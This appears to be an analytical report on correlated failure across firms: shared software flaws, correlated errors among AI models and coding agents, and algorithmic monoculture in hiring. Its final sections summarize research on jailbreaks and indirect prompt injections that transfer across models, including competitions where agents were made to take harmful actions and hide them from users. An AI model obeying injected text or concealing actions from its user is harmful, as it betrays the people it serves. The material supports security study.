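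None of this is evidence about $r$. The study counts each firm's breaches in each year and compares firms to find which have more. Its regressions also subtract whatever all firms share in a given year, so if one flaw had breached hundreds of them in 2014, the adjustment for that year would have removed much of the event. Eleven years of records can also easily miss a rare joint failure. In the 100-firm example, there is an 80% chance that the single product has no breach in that time, compared with 19% for the five products.

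University departments often buy their own systems, so universities can be used to study how much trouble mixed systems cause. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, studied 504 US institutions over four years. Those that made technology decisions centrally had fewer breaches, and the difference was larger where the systems were more varied. In Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), the researchers explain that a single department can seldom afford a security specialist but a central office can. The office can also warn every department when it learns of a weakness and deploy a countermeasure everywhere.

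This finding suggests that much of the danger in a mixed network comes from nobody being in charge of all of it. But it is a correlation, and universities that centralize may be better run in other ways. Like Chu and Cavusoglu's study, it is about variety inside an organization, so it isn't evidence against variety between organizations, where each security team may have only one system to look after.

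### One fix and one strong supplier

Two other arguments for uniformity do apply between firms. One is that a single fix can reach everyone, as when the large web hosts patched PHP for their customers. A common product helps less when customers have to install the fix themselves, because the delay is at their end. Geer and colleagues cite data on 300 companies. Those with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 47 days longer than those with up to 500 to patch half of the flaws that attackers had not yet used, and 157 days longer to patch three quarters of them. A single update channel can also deliver a faulty file, as CrowdStrike's did.

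The other argument is that large suppliers defend better than small customers can. Geer and colleagues compare a small firm that stops 75% of attacks with a large provider that stops 99.9%. If attackers would target the small firm once, it is safer with the provider as long as the provider faces at most 287 attacks in the same period, because the provider's chance of stopping all 287 is $0.999^{287}$, or about 75%. If attackers would target the small firm twice, the limit is 575.

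At the break-even point, each firm has a 25% chance of a breach whether it defends itself or uses the provider. If 1,000 such firms defend themselves and fail independently, about 250 suffer a breach, with a standard deviation of about 14. If they all use the provider, and a successful attack on it reaches every customer, there is a 75% chance that no firm suffers a breach and a 25% chance that all 1,000 do.

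Some evidence suggests that the advantage in defense is real. The same researchers, Liu, Huang and Lucas, found in an earlier conference paper, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing*, that universities that outsourced their security were less likely to suffer a breach, after correcting for the fact that they had chosen to outsource. Competition may also weaken security. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) model companies that hold clients' money and data in financial markets. When several compete, they charge lower fees and spend less on security, and they can end up more vulnerable than a monopoly. The clients in the model still prefer several providers. This is a theoretical result for one industry, but it supports the assumption in the 100-firm example that five smaller products would each be weaker than one large one.

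### Why firms choose the same supplier

Firms don't always avoid their competitors' suppliers, and some have reason to choose them. Yeo, Hidaji and colleagues, in *IT Service Disruptions and Provider Choice* (2025), model competing firms that can use the same provider or different ones. Their choice depends on what customers do after a failure. If customers stay put, or blame the whole industry and leave it, firms prefer different providers when the providers are equally good. If many customers would switch to a competitor that is still working, firms prefer the same provider. The likely reason is that a firm that fails alone loses customers to its rivals, but when all the firms fail together, customers have no working competitor to switch to.

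When competing firms fail together, their customers are hurt because they cannot switch, and the firms are protected for the same reason. In April 2019 a computer failure at AeroData, which calculates flight plans for more than 100 clients, delayed hundreds of flights at Southwest, United, American and Delta. Passengers could not avoid the delay by switching among these airlines, so none of the four lost much business to the others.

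Yeo and colleagues also talked informally with executives in several industries. Some said they had no choice because only one provider met all their needs. Another deliberately picked the vendors used by competitors one size larger, to grow the way they had. Chu and Cavusoglu likewise found that firms were more inclined to use few vendors when others in their industry did, though the effect was small. They suggest that companies trust what their competitors use and assume the popular product reflects best practice in their field.

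In Yeo and colleagues' model, firms also prefer the common provider when the alternatives tend to fail at the same time, as they may if they are built on similar technology. Shared components therefore reduce the benefit of variety, as the library did in the 100-firm example, and give each firm one less reason to choose a different supplier.

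## Errors that different AI models share

Rival programs often share a weakness because they contain the same library, but AI models from rival companies can share weaknesses without any common code because they learned from much of the same public text. A firm that uses a different model from its competitors may therefore still make the same mistakes. How often this happens is hard to tell, because two models with nothing in common will also miss the same questions if those questions are difficult.

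### Joint errors and hard questions

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a test correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose neither model misses any question in the easy half of the test, so each is wrong on 40% of the hard half. If their errors are independent within the hard half, both are wrong on 16% of those questions, which is 8% of the whole test. The rate of joint errors has doubled because the questions differ in difficulty, without any hidden link between the models.

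The formula for a shared software flaw applies here, with $q$ as the share of hard questions and $u$ as the error rate on them. If $q=0.5$ and $u=0.4$, the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.25.

Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule in the 1980s for software written by separate teams, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI models:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \text{Cov}(e_1,e_2).$$

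Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' overall error rates, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their chances of error on a particular question. The covariance is positive if questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and in the example it is 0.04. To compare pairs of models, Ghanem divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the models failed independently. In the example, this ratio is 2.

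Only the 8% joint error rate matters to the people harmed, but its cause matters to a firm considering switching models. If the extra 4 points come from hard questions, an equally good model from another company will get those questions wrong too. If they come from the models' common origin, a model with a different background might not make the same errors.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice tests. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm contained 71 models' answers to 14,042. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

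The leaderboard analysis covered only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33% of the time. The actual average was 60%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

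Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A buyer who used one as a backup for the other would have gained almost no protection.

When two models both answered a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate models. In the regression for Helm, two average models from different companies gave the same wrong answer in about 60% of these cases, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate did so in about 74%. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points.

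Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because people who write tests include wrong answers that look right. If 75% of all wrong answers to a question go to one tempting option and the rest split evenly between the other two, two unconnected models will agree 59% of the time when both are wrong, which is almost exactly the average on Helm. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth and may attract better models. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise measured agreement, since accurate models would agree on the right answer and the test would count this as a shared error.

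The way a study defines an error can also create correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus that had already happened or failed to happen. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters.

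But both errors are measured against the same outcome, so they can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose between 30% and 70%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.86. We can therefore learn little from the 0.77 alone, and the comparison with people is fair only if the human figure comes from errors defined in the same way.

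Spiro also tested whether the models influenced human forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than the outcomes would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

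### Hard for whom?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the Helm and Hugging Face answers with a stricter baseline. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test taker and the question:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ right on question } i)=\sigma(a_i\theta_j+d_i).$$

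The number $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ measures how easy the question is, and $a_i$ measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method could also estimate which wrong answers models tended to choose.

When every question was given the same difficulty, the models' errors looked at least as correlated as in earlier studies. Letting the difficulty vary removed most of the correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs. On the varying-difficulty baseline, the models on HELM look almost independent.

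Estimating question difficulty from the models' own answers can hide the correlation between their errors. Suppose an analyst tests ten copies of a model that is 80% accurate. All ten miss the same fifth of the questions, so the analyst concludes that those questions are impossible and the rest trivial. After adjusting for difficulty, the analyst finds no correlation among the copies. Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the errors looked unrelated. Correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as they added models from other companies, which got some of the "impossible" questions right.

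Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any set of answers look independent. A study that finds no shared error may therefore have tested independent models, or models so alike that nothing in the data reveals it. The researchers can't tell which is true of Helm. On Hugging Face, which has many more independent contributors, the models fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to what they were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence that models with a common origin do share some errors. They advise other researchers to include models from varied sources, justify the baseline before looking at the data, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

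Difficulty can be a common cause of errors across firms. If every model misses a question because they all drew on the same misleading web pages, the question counts as hard under item response theory, but the firms that rely on those models will still make the same mistake.

### Accuracy or variety

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, avoid much of the argument about baselines by splitting joint error into two parts:

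$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first part is the rate expected if the errors were independent, and the second depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the errors. In the example with the hard half, the first part is 4% and the second is 0.25 × 0.16 = 4%.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, from five families judge whether claims were true, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false claim. They recorded each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity while it processes the claim.

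With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint error rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because two of the families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing families still changed joint error by at most one percentage point.

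Accuracy had a larger effect. Reading the probe instead of the model's answer cut joint error from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all the improvement came from the independent part, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlated part fell from 4.0% to 3.7%.

The formula shows why. For two models that are each 80% accurate, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of questions both get wrong by 1.6 percentage points. Raising both to 85% accuracy at the original correlation reduces it by 2.9 points. Better models lower each firm's chance of a mistake, $p$, so they can share fewer errors in total even if their remaining errors are more correlated. Two models that are 95% accurate with a correlation of 0.6 are both wrong on about 3% of questions, compared with 8% in the first example. But when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 62% of the time, up from 40%.

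Joint error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, so the particular pair matters far more than whether its models come from different families. A firm would have to measure its own pair, but it usually has no answer key. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both, they share an error.

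On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the cases in which two models agreed on a claim were joint errors, but this check could prove only 2% to 11%. The check misses any pair that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so a model that never contradicts itself would pass however often it was wrong.

### Programs by people and by AI tools

In the early 1980s, engineers were using separately written programs to catch each other's errors. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control parts of its wings and disconnected the system if their results differed. Swedish railways turned signals red when their two programs disagreed. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

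Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

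About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved students from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does on a computer that rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that compilers and testing catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, the errors that remain after careful checking will be more correlated than the original errors.

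Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27, by students | 48, by AI tools |
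| Never failed in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | About 126 | About 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

One bad program makes the excess over independence look misleadingly small for the AI programs, at under 4 times instead of 10. That program failed 10,469 times, and the failures it would share with the others by chance account for about three quarters of the 115 expected joint failures. The 17 programs in Rust produced 419 joint failures, compared with about 5 expected under independence. Those in Pascal and in Python also produced 419 each.

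One mistake accounts for most of the shared errors. Two of the specification's conditions depend on whether a circle of a given size can contain three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a long, flat triangle.

Ron and colleagues then tried every group of three programs, taking the majority's answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. Much of that drop is due to the bad program, which raised the average for single programs. The other 47 averaged only about 173 failures each. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times on average. A majority vote corrects a mistake that only one program makes, but if two of the three programs use the wrong circle, they outvote the correct one.

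Every program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screening also passed all of the million tests. Using only Codex would have worked better than voting among all five tools, but nobody could have known this before the tests, and the result comes from a single task.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered more tasks. Twelve models, most of them small or fairly old, wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Varying the instructions to the models had almost no effect.

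Mixing models captured more of the possible gain, but the mixed groups had an average reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.94 for groups of five from one model. Strong models probably supplied more of the single-model groups, because more of their programs passed the initial screening.

Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlap more on extreme inputs than on ordinary ones, but most of the difference comes from the number of tests. Their overlap score, where 0 means independence, was 3.39 for extreme inputs and 2.04 for ordinary ones. The score is the correlation multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about 21 extreme inputs and ten ordinary ones. After adjusting for this, both scores correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

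In their data the failures of stronger models were more distinct, while Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors. The difference may come from the tests, since a wrong program can fail in many ways but a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. The questions that strong models still miss are also likely to be those with a tempting wrong answer. Neither study settles whether shared errors will become more or less common as models improve.

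### When shared errors become shared failures

All of these studies put the same questions to every model, whereas firms mostly ask different questions. If 1,000 firms use a model that misreads 1% of invoices, each firm misreads about 1% of its own invoices every month, with no month much worse than another. The firms make the same kind of mistake, but their bad months do not coincide.

AI models' mistakes coincide if many firms face the same new problem at once. Suppose a new kind of fraud appears, by chance or because a criminal has tested it on a model, and that model has a 20% chance of missing it. If 100 firms use the model, there is a 20% chance that the fraud gets past all of them.

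Suppose the 100 firms in the earlier example are divided evenly among five equally good models. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least three models miss the fraud, exposing 60 or more firms, is about 6%. But if half of all new frauds are easy to spot and each model independently misses 40% of the others, that chance rises to about 16%, not much better than the 20% with one model. The chance that all five miss it is only 0.5%. In this second case, the models' errors have a correlation of 0.25, which removes most of the protection that variety gives against a failure of more than half the firms, though variety still helps prevent a failure of every firm.

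### Two employers and one ranking

Sharing a model can do harm even without a shock such as a new type of fraud. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own human judge or with an algorithm that both can use. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

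Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 6 and 0 to an employer. An algorithm always ranks the best candidate first and ranks the second-best second 75% of the time. Human judges rank the candidates independently of each other. Each judge ranks all three correctly 90% of the time, and otherwise puts the worst first and the best second.

If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires first gets 10. The other takes the next name on the same list and gets 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 on average, so together they average 14.5.

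If both firms use human judges, the firm that hires first gets 9 on average. Nine times in ten it takes the best candidate, and the second firm's judge then picks the second-best 90% of the time, so the second firm averages 5.4. One time in ten the first firm takes the worst candidate, and the second firm gets the best, worth 10. Overall, the second firm averages 5.86, and the two firms together average 14.86.

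The table gives one firm's average result, counting both possible positions in the order.

| | Competitor uses the algorithm | Competitor uses a human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.25 | 7.525 |
| Firm uses a human judge | 7.20 | 7.43 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both use it and each gets 7.25. If both used human judges, each would get 7.43, but a firm that switched back alone would get 7.20.

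This trap exists only for algorithms that get the second place right between about 73% and 81% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does better with a human judge. Above it, the two firms together are better off with the algorithm. The loss from the trap is about 2.4%.

The example also produces the paradox more easily than Kleinberg and Raghavan's model does, because the example's algorithm is worse than a human judge at telling the second-best candidate from the worst. In their model, the more accurate ranking is at least as good at picking from whichever candidates remain. Their result needs two other conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on either list must be better on average than the second name on that list. A firm that hires second then does better with an independent list than with the rest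 of its competitor's list. Second, a firm must do better when its competitor ranks less accurately, because the competitor leaves better candidates behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human judges. A firm whose competitor uses the algorithm prefers a human judge, whose ranking is independent of the competitor's. If the algorithm is made more accurate, it reaches a point where the firm is indifferent between the two. If the competitor then switched to a human judge, the firm would gain from the weaker competition, so both firms would do better if both used human judges than if both used the algorithm. If the algorithm is made slightly more accurate still, each firm strictly prefers it, but most of that difference in outcomes remains. So for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though both would do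 better with human judges.

Sharing an algorithm doesn't always make firms worse off. In one standard model of ranking, it makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using its competitor's algorithm than by using an equally accurate independent judge. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are small. The loss was about 4% in a simple case with three candidates, and in a case with three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 instead of 0.552. The theory allows much larger losses if some candidates cost more than they are worth.

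Later work is mostly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in such a hiring market and finds no serious risk to overall welfare, though it leaves open how far this extends to other models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies firms that see the same scores and compete for the same candidates, and finds that welfare improves greatly when firms act strategically on the scores instead of following the algorithm's recommendation.

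The human judges in the model are also more independent than real ones would be. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Ghanem points out that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer judging independently, so a recruiter who sees the algorithm's score first may add little.

### Whether the same people are turned away everywhere

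The most common objection to a shared hiring algorithm, argued by Kathleen Creel and several co-authors, is that if all employers use it, every employer will reject the people it underrates. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject this argument in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, although Raghavan had helped write the case against shared algorithms five years earlier.

If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms share an algorithm or each use a different one. When they share one, a candidate whom one firm passes over can be next on the list for another. With 90 different algorithms, a candidate can be second on every list and still get no job, because each firm has a different first choice.

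When two firms each hire one of three candidates, a given candidate is not hired in 2 of 6 cases if the firms share one random ranking, and in 12 of 36 cases if each uses its own independent random ranking. The chance is one third either way.

Groups are a harder case, because a biased algorithm could rank all members of one group at the bottom. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the risk of shutting out a whole group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If each is extremely biased against some group, a shared algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while several algorithms might not. If none is that biased, a shared algorithm never shuts out a whole group, but several algorithms together still could, through an unlucky combination of choices. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

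The argument about the number of jobs works for hiring, but not for decisions without a fixed number of places. Suppose ten banks each screen the same 1,000 customers for fraud, and each bank's model wrongly flags 1% of them. If the banks share a model, the same ten innocent people can't open an account at any of them. If the models' errors are independent, each bank still turns away ten people, but these refusals are spread across about 96 people, and almost certainly nobody is refused by all ten banks.

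Kim and colleagues' simulations with real résumés show how much the result depends on this assumption. In one simulation, each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants, regardless of whom the others chose. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when the employers used randomly chosen AI models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% may not all be due to shared error.

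In another simulation, each of 30 employers had one job and each of 60 applicants could accept only one offer, so the number of people without a job was fixed, as Hedden and Raghavan assume. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose. Among the markets that used AI models, employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best when each used one of the latest models from different companies. These models had more correlated errors than models picked at random, but their accuracy again mattered more.

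Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that many independent judgments contain more information than one. They cite a model by Peng and Garg in which each employer uses a different, equally accurate algorithm. As the number of employers grows, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches certainty, which no single imperfect algorithm can match. Hedden and Raghavan propose combining the algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores, and having every employer use it. The combined algorithm could do at least as well as the separate ones, though they are unsure whether rival companies could build it. Averaging would not remove errors that all the algorithms share, and every employer would depend on whoever ran the combined system.

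## Attacks that work on many AI models

Firms that share an AI model's errors won't necessarily suffer losses at the same time if those errors occur by accident. An attacker can make the losses coincide by sending the same input to every firm in the same week.

*Breaking* a model means making it do something its developer trained it to refuse, or making it follow an outsider's instructions instead of its user's. The second kind matters more for breaches because many firms now run AI *agents*, programs in which a model reads emails, web pages and files and acts on them. An outsider who gets text into one of those documents may be able to steer the agent. A transferable attack, which breaks models other than the one it was made for, resembles an exploit that works on several rival products. Each additional model it breaks adds users to $N$ in the attacker's condition, at almost no extra cost.

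### Why one input can break several models

Rival models train on much of the same public text, have nearly the same design and go through similar training to follow instructions. Some also train on other models' outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and volunteers have trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus. A weakness that comes from any of these sources is likely to affect other models that share that source.

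Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this idea on 20 open-weight models from three families. To measure how similar two models were, they found the 100 other prompts closest to each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's internal activity, then measured how much the two models' lists overlapped. They also ran 10,329 known attack inputs on every model, ten times each.

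The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength against one predicted its success against the other. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones, so similarity seems to be sufficient for an attack to transfer but not necessary.

To test whether similarity causes carry-over, Angell and colleagues made three models more similar to a teacher model from another family by training them on its answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The overlap rose by 0.10 to 0.14, and inputs that broke the students then worked better on the teacher. The teacher had not changed, so it can't have become easier to break. Since harmless answers were enough, a company that sells access to a model can't prevent this by withholding harmful ones.

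### Counting the inputs an attacker needs

Researchers usually report an attack success rate for each model separately. Suppose each of eight models fails on at least one input, so the attack success rate is 100% for every model. These rates would be the same whether one input breaks all eight models or each model needs a different one. Counting how many models a single input breaks is more informative, but it doesn't measure how much more work it takes to break the rest.

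Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure that covers both. *Systemic adversarial robustness* is the smallest number of distinct attack inputs that breaks a given share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group:

$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta}=\frac{1}{M}\,\min\{|V| : V \text{ breaks at least a share } 1-\delta \text{ of the } M \text{ models}\}.$$

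Here $V$ is a set of inputs and $\delta$ is the share of models that the attacker is content to leave unbroken.

Suppose one input breaks models 1 to 5, a second breaks models 5 to 7 and a third breaks only model 8. Breaking all eight takes three inputs, so the score is 3/8. Breaking six or seven takes two inputs (2/8), and breaking five takes one (1/8). An attacker who wants to break many models with few inputs might stop after the first, because the other two together add only three models.

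A low score means that the models share weaknesses, but a high score is ambiguous because the score is 1 by definition when no set of inputs can break the required share of the models. Eight identical models that nobody can break therefore score the same as eight different models that each take a different input to break.

Finding the exact smallest set of inputs that breaks every model is impractical for large groups, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for an input that breaks as many models as possible, remove those models and repeat. This can use more inputs than necessary. If one input breaks models 1 to 4, another 5 to 8 and a third 2 to 6, the procedure starts with the third and ends up using all three, although the first two would be enough. For eight models, the count is at most about three times the true minimum, provided the search finds the best input at each step. A real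 search may miss some inputs, so a better attack could show that the true score is lower.

### Experiments with variety and distillation

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on three groups of 20 small programs that read handwritten digits. Programs in the least varied group differed only in their random starting values. Those in the middle group also differed in training data and method, and those in the most varied group differed in design as well. The most varied group scored well above the other two when the attacker could change each pixel only slightly, and it still scored highest as the permitted change grew.

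The researchers then used one larger network to label 240,000 images of digits and trained the 20 varied programs on those labels. Afterwards, an attacker needed far fewer inputs to break 85% of the programs, although the success rate against each individual program had barely changed.

The language-model experiments used an automated search for inputs that would make the models comply with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. One group had six models, five from the Qwen family, and the other had eight from five developers. Both groups were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus.

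| Mean number of inputs needed | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| To break all eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| To break four of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| To break all six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| To break three of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Even before the training, a single input usually worked on half of the six models, which is unsurprising because five of them belong to one family. Training with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher lowered the count for all eight models by 25% but for all six by only 6%. Further training with Claude Opus as the teacher lowered these counts by 6% and 44%, respectively.

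Some of the fall may not be due to shared weaknesses. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless, and it takes fewer inputs to break a set of weaker models even if their weaknesses are unrelated. Suppose each new input has an independent 50% chance of breaking each of eight models. Breaking all eight then takes about 4.4 inputs on average. If the chance rises to 60%, it takes about 3.5, a fall of more than a fifth.

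Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues partly answer this objection with results from a third group, of ten small models. The score for breaking 85% of the group fell by 15.0%, while the models' average robustness to attacks on them individually fell by only 5.3%. How convincing that gap is depends on how robust the models were at first. For models with independent weaknesses, a 5.3% loss of robustness would lower the score by about 6% if they had initially resisted half of all inputs, but by nearly 19% if they had resisted 80%. A better test would compare these models with others trained for just as long, each on a different teacher's outputs. For now, Angell and colleagues' result is better evidence that distillation itself spreads weaknesses, because the model under attack stayed the same.

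The counts have other limits. The main search needed the probabilities each model gives to possible next words, which anyone can read from an open model but commercial providers seldom reveal in full. The six original models were base models without safety training, so it is unclear what an attack on them had to overcome. The same trend appeared with other search methods, but any estimate depends on the attacks tried. HarmBench also tests whether a model will help a user do harm, while an intruder needs a firm's agent to obey someone other than its user.

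### Carry-over between commercial models

In a public competition in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more than 60,000 successful attacks, with at least one against every model.

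The organizers then took inputs that had broken one model and tried them on the others. Many worked across providers, and they carried over especially often between models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the results, Zou put the share of attacks that carry over at 15% to 50%. A selection of the successful inputs also worked on two models that had not been in the competition, so a new model can have weaknesses that attackers already know how to use.

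The second competition was closer to an attack by an outsider who plants text in a document. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

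Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful inputs on all 13 models and two others. Attacks transferred mostly from models that were harder to break to weaker ones. The 44 inputs that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. At those rates, an average one would break six to eleven of the 14 other models. None of the inputs taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

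The rates for the 44 are higher than they look, because an input did not always work a second time even on the model it first broke. On Claude and GPT models, repeats succeeded at least 50% of the time. So an input that broke the strongest model worked about as reliably on some weaker models as on the strongest one.

This asymmetry affects $p$, a firm's own chance of a breach, and $r$, the correlation between firms, differently. A firm that moves to the strongest model lowers its $p$, since attacks developed on weaker models mostly don't work on it. But an input that does break the strongest model will probably break many of the others, so the firm's rare failures will tend to coincide with other firms' failures. Firms on weaker models get little protection from using different models, because attacks that break stronger models often work on theirs too.

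Developing an attack input on the strongest model is harder. About one attempt in 200 against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with one in 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker with several weak targets may never try the strongest model.

Dziemian and colleagues also found groups of nearly identical inputs. The largest contained 63, all from one participant. Together, they worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by CAISI, the US government's center for AI testing, suggests that such inputs may exploit a shared weakness in how models follow instructions.

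The competition probably exaggerates both the danger of the attacks and how well they carry over from one model to another. Participants saw the agent's conversation in advance, which a real attacker seldom can, and could adapt attacks that worked on one model to another. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. In the one direct comparison, on Kimi K2, reasoning cut the success rate of the rerun inputs from 35% to 30%.

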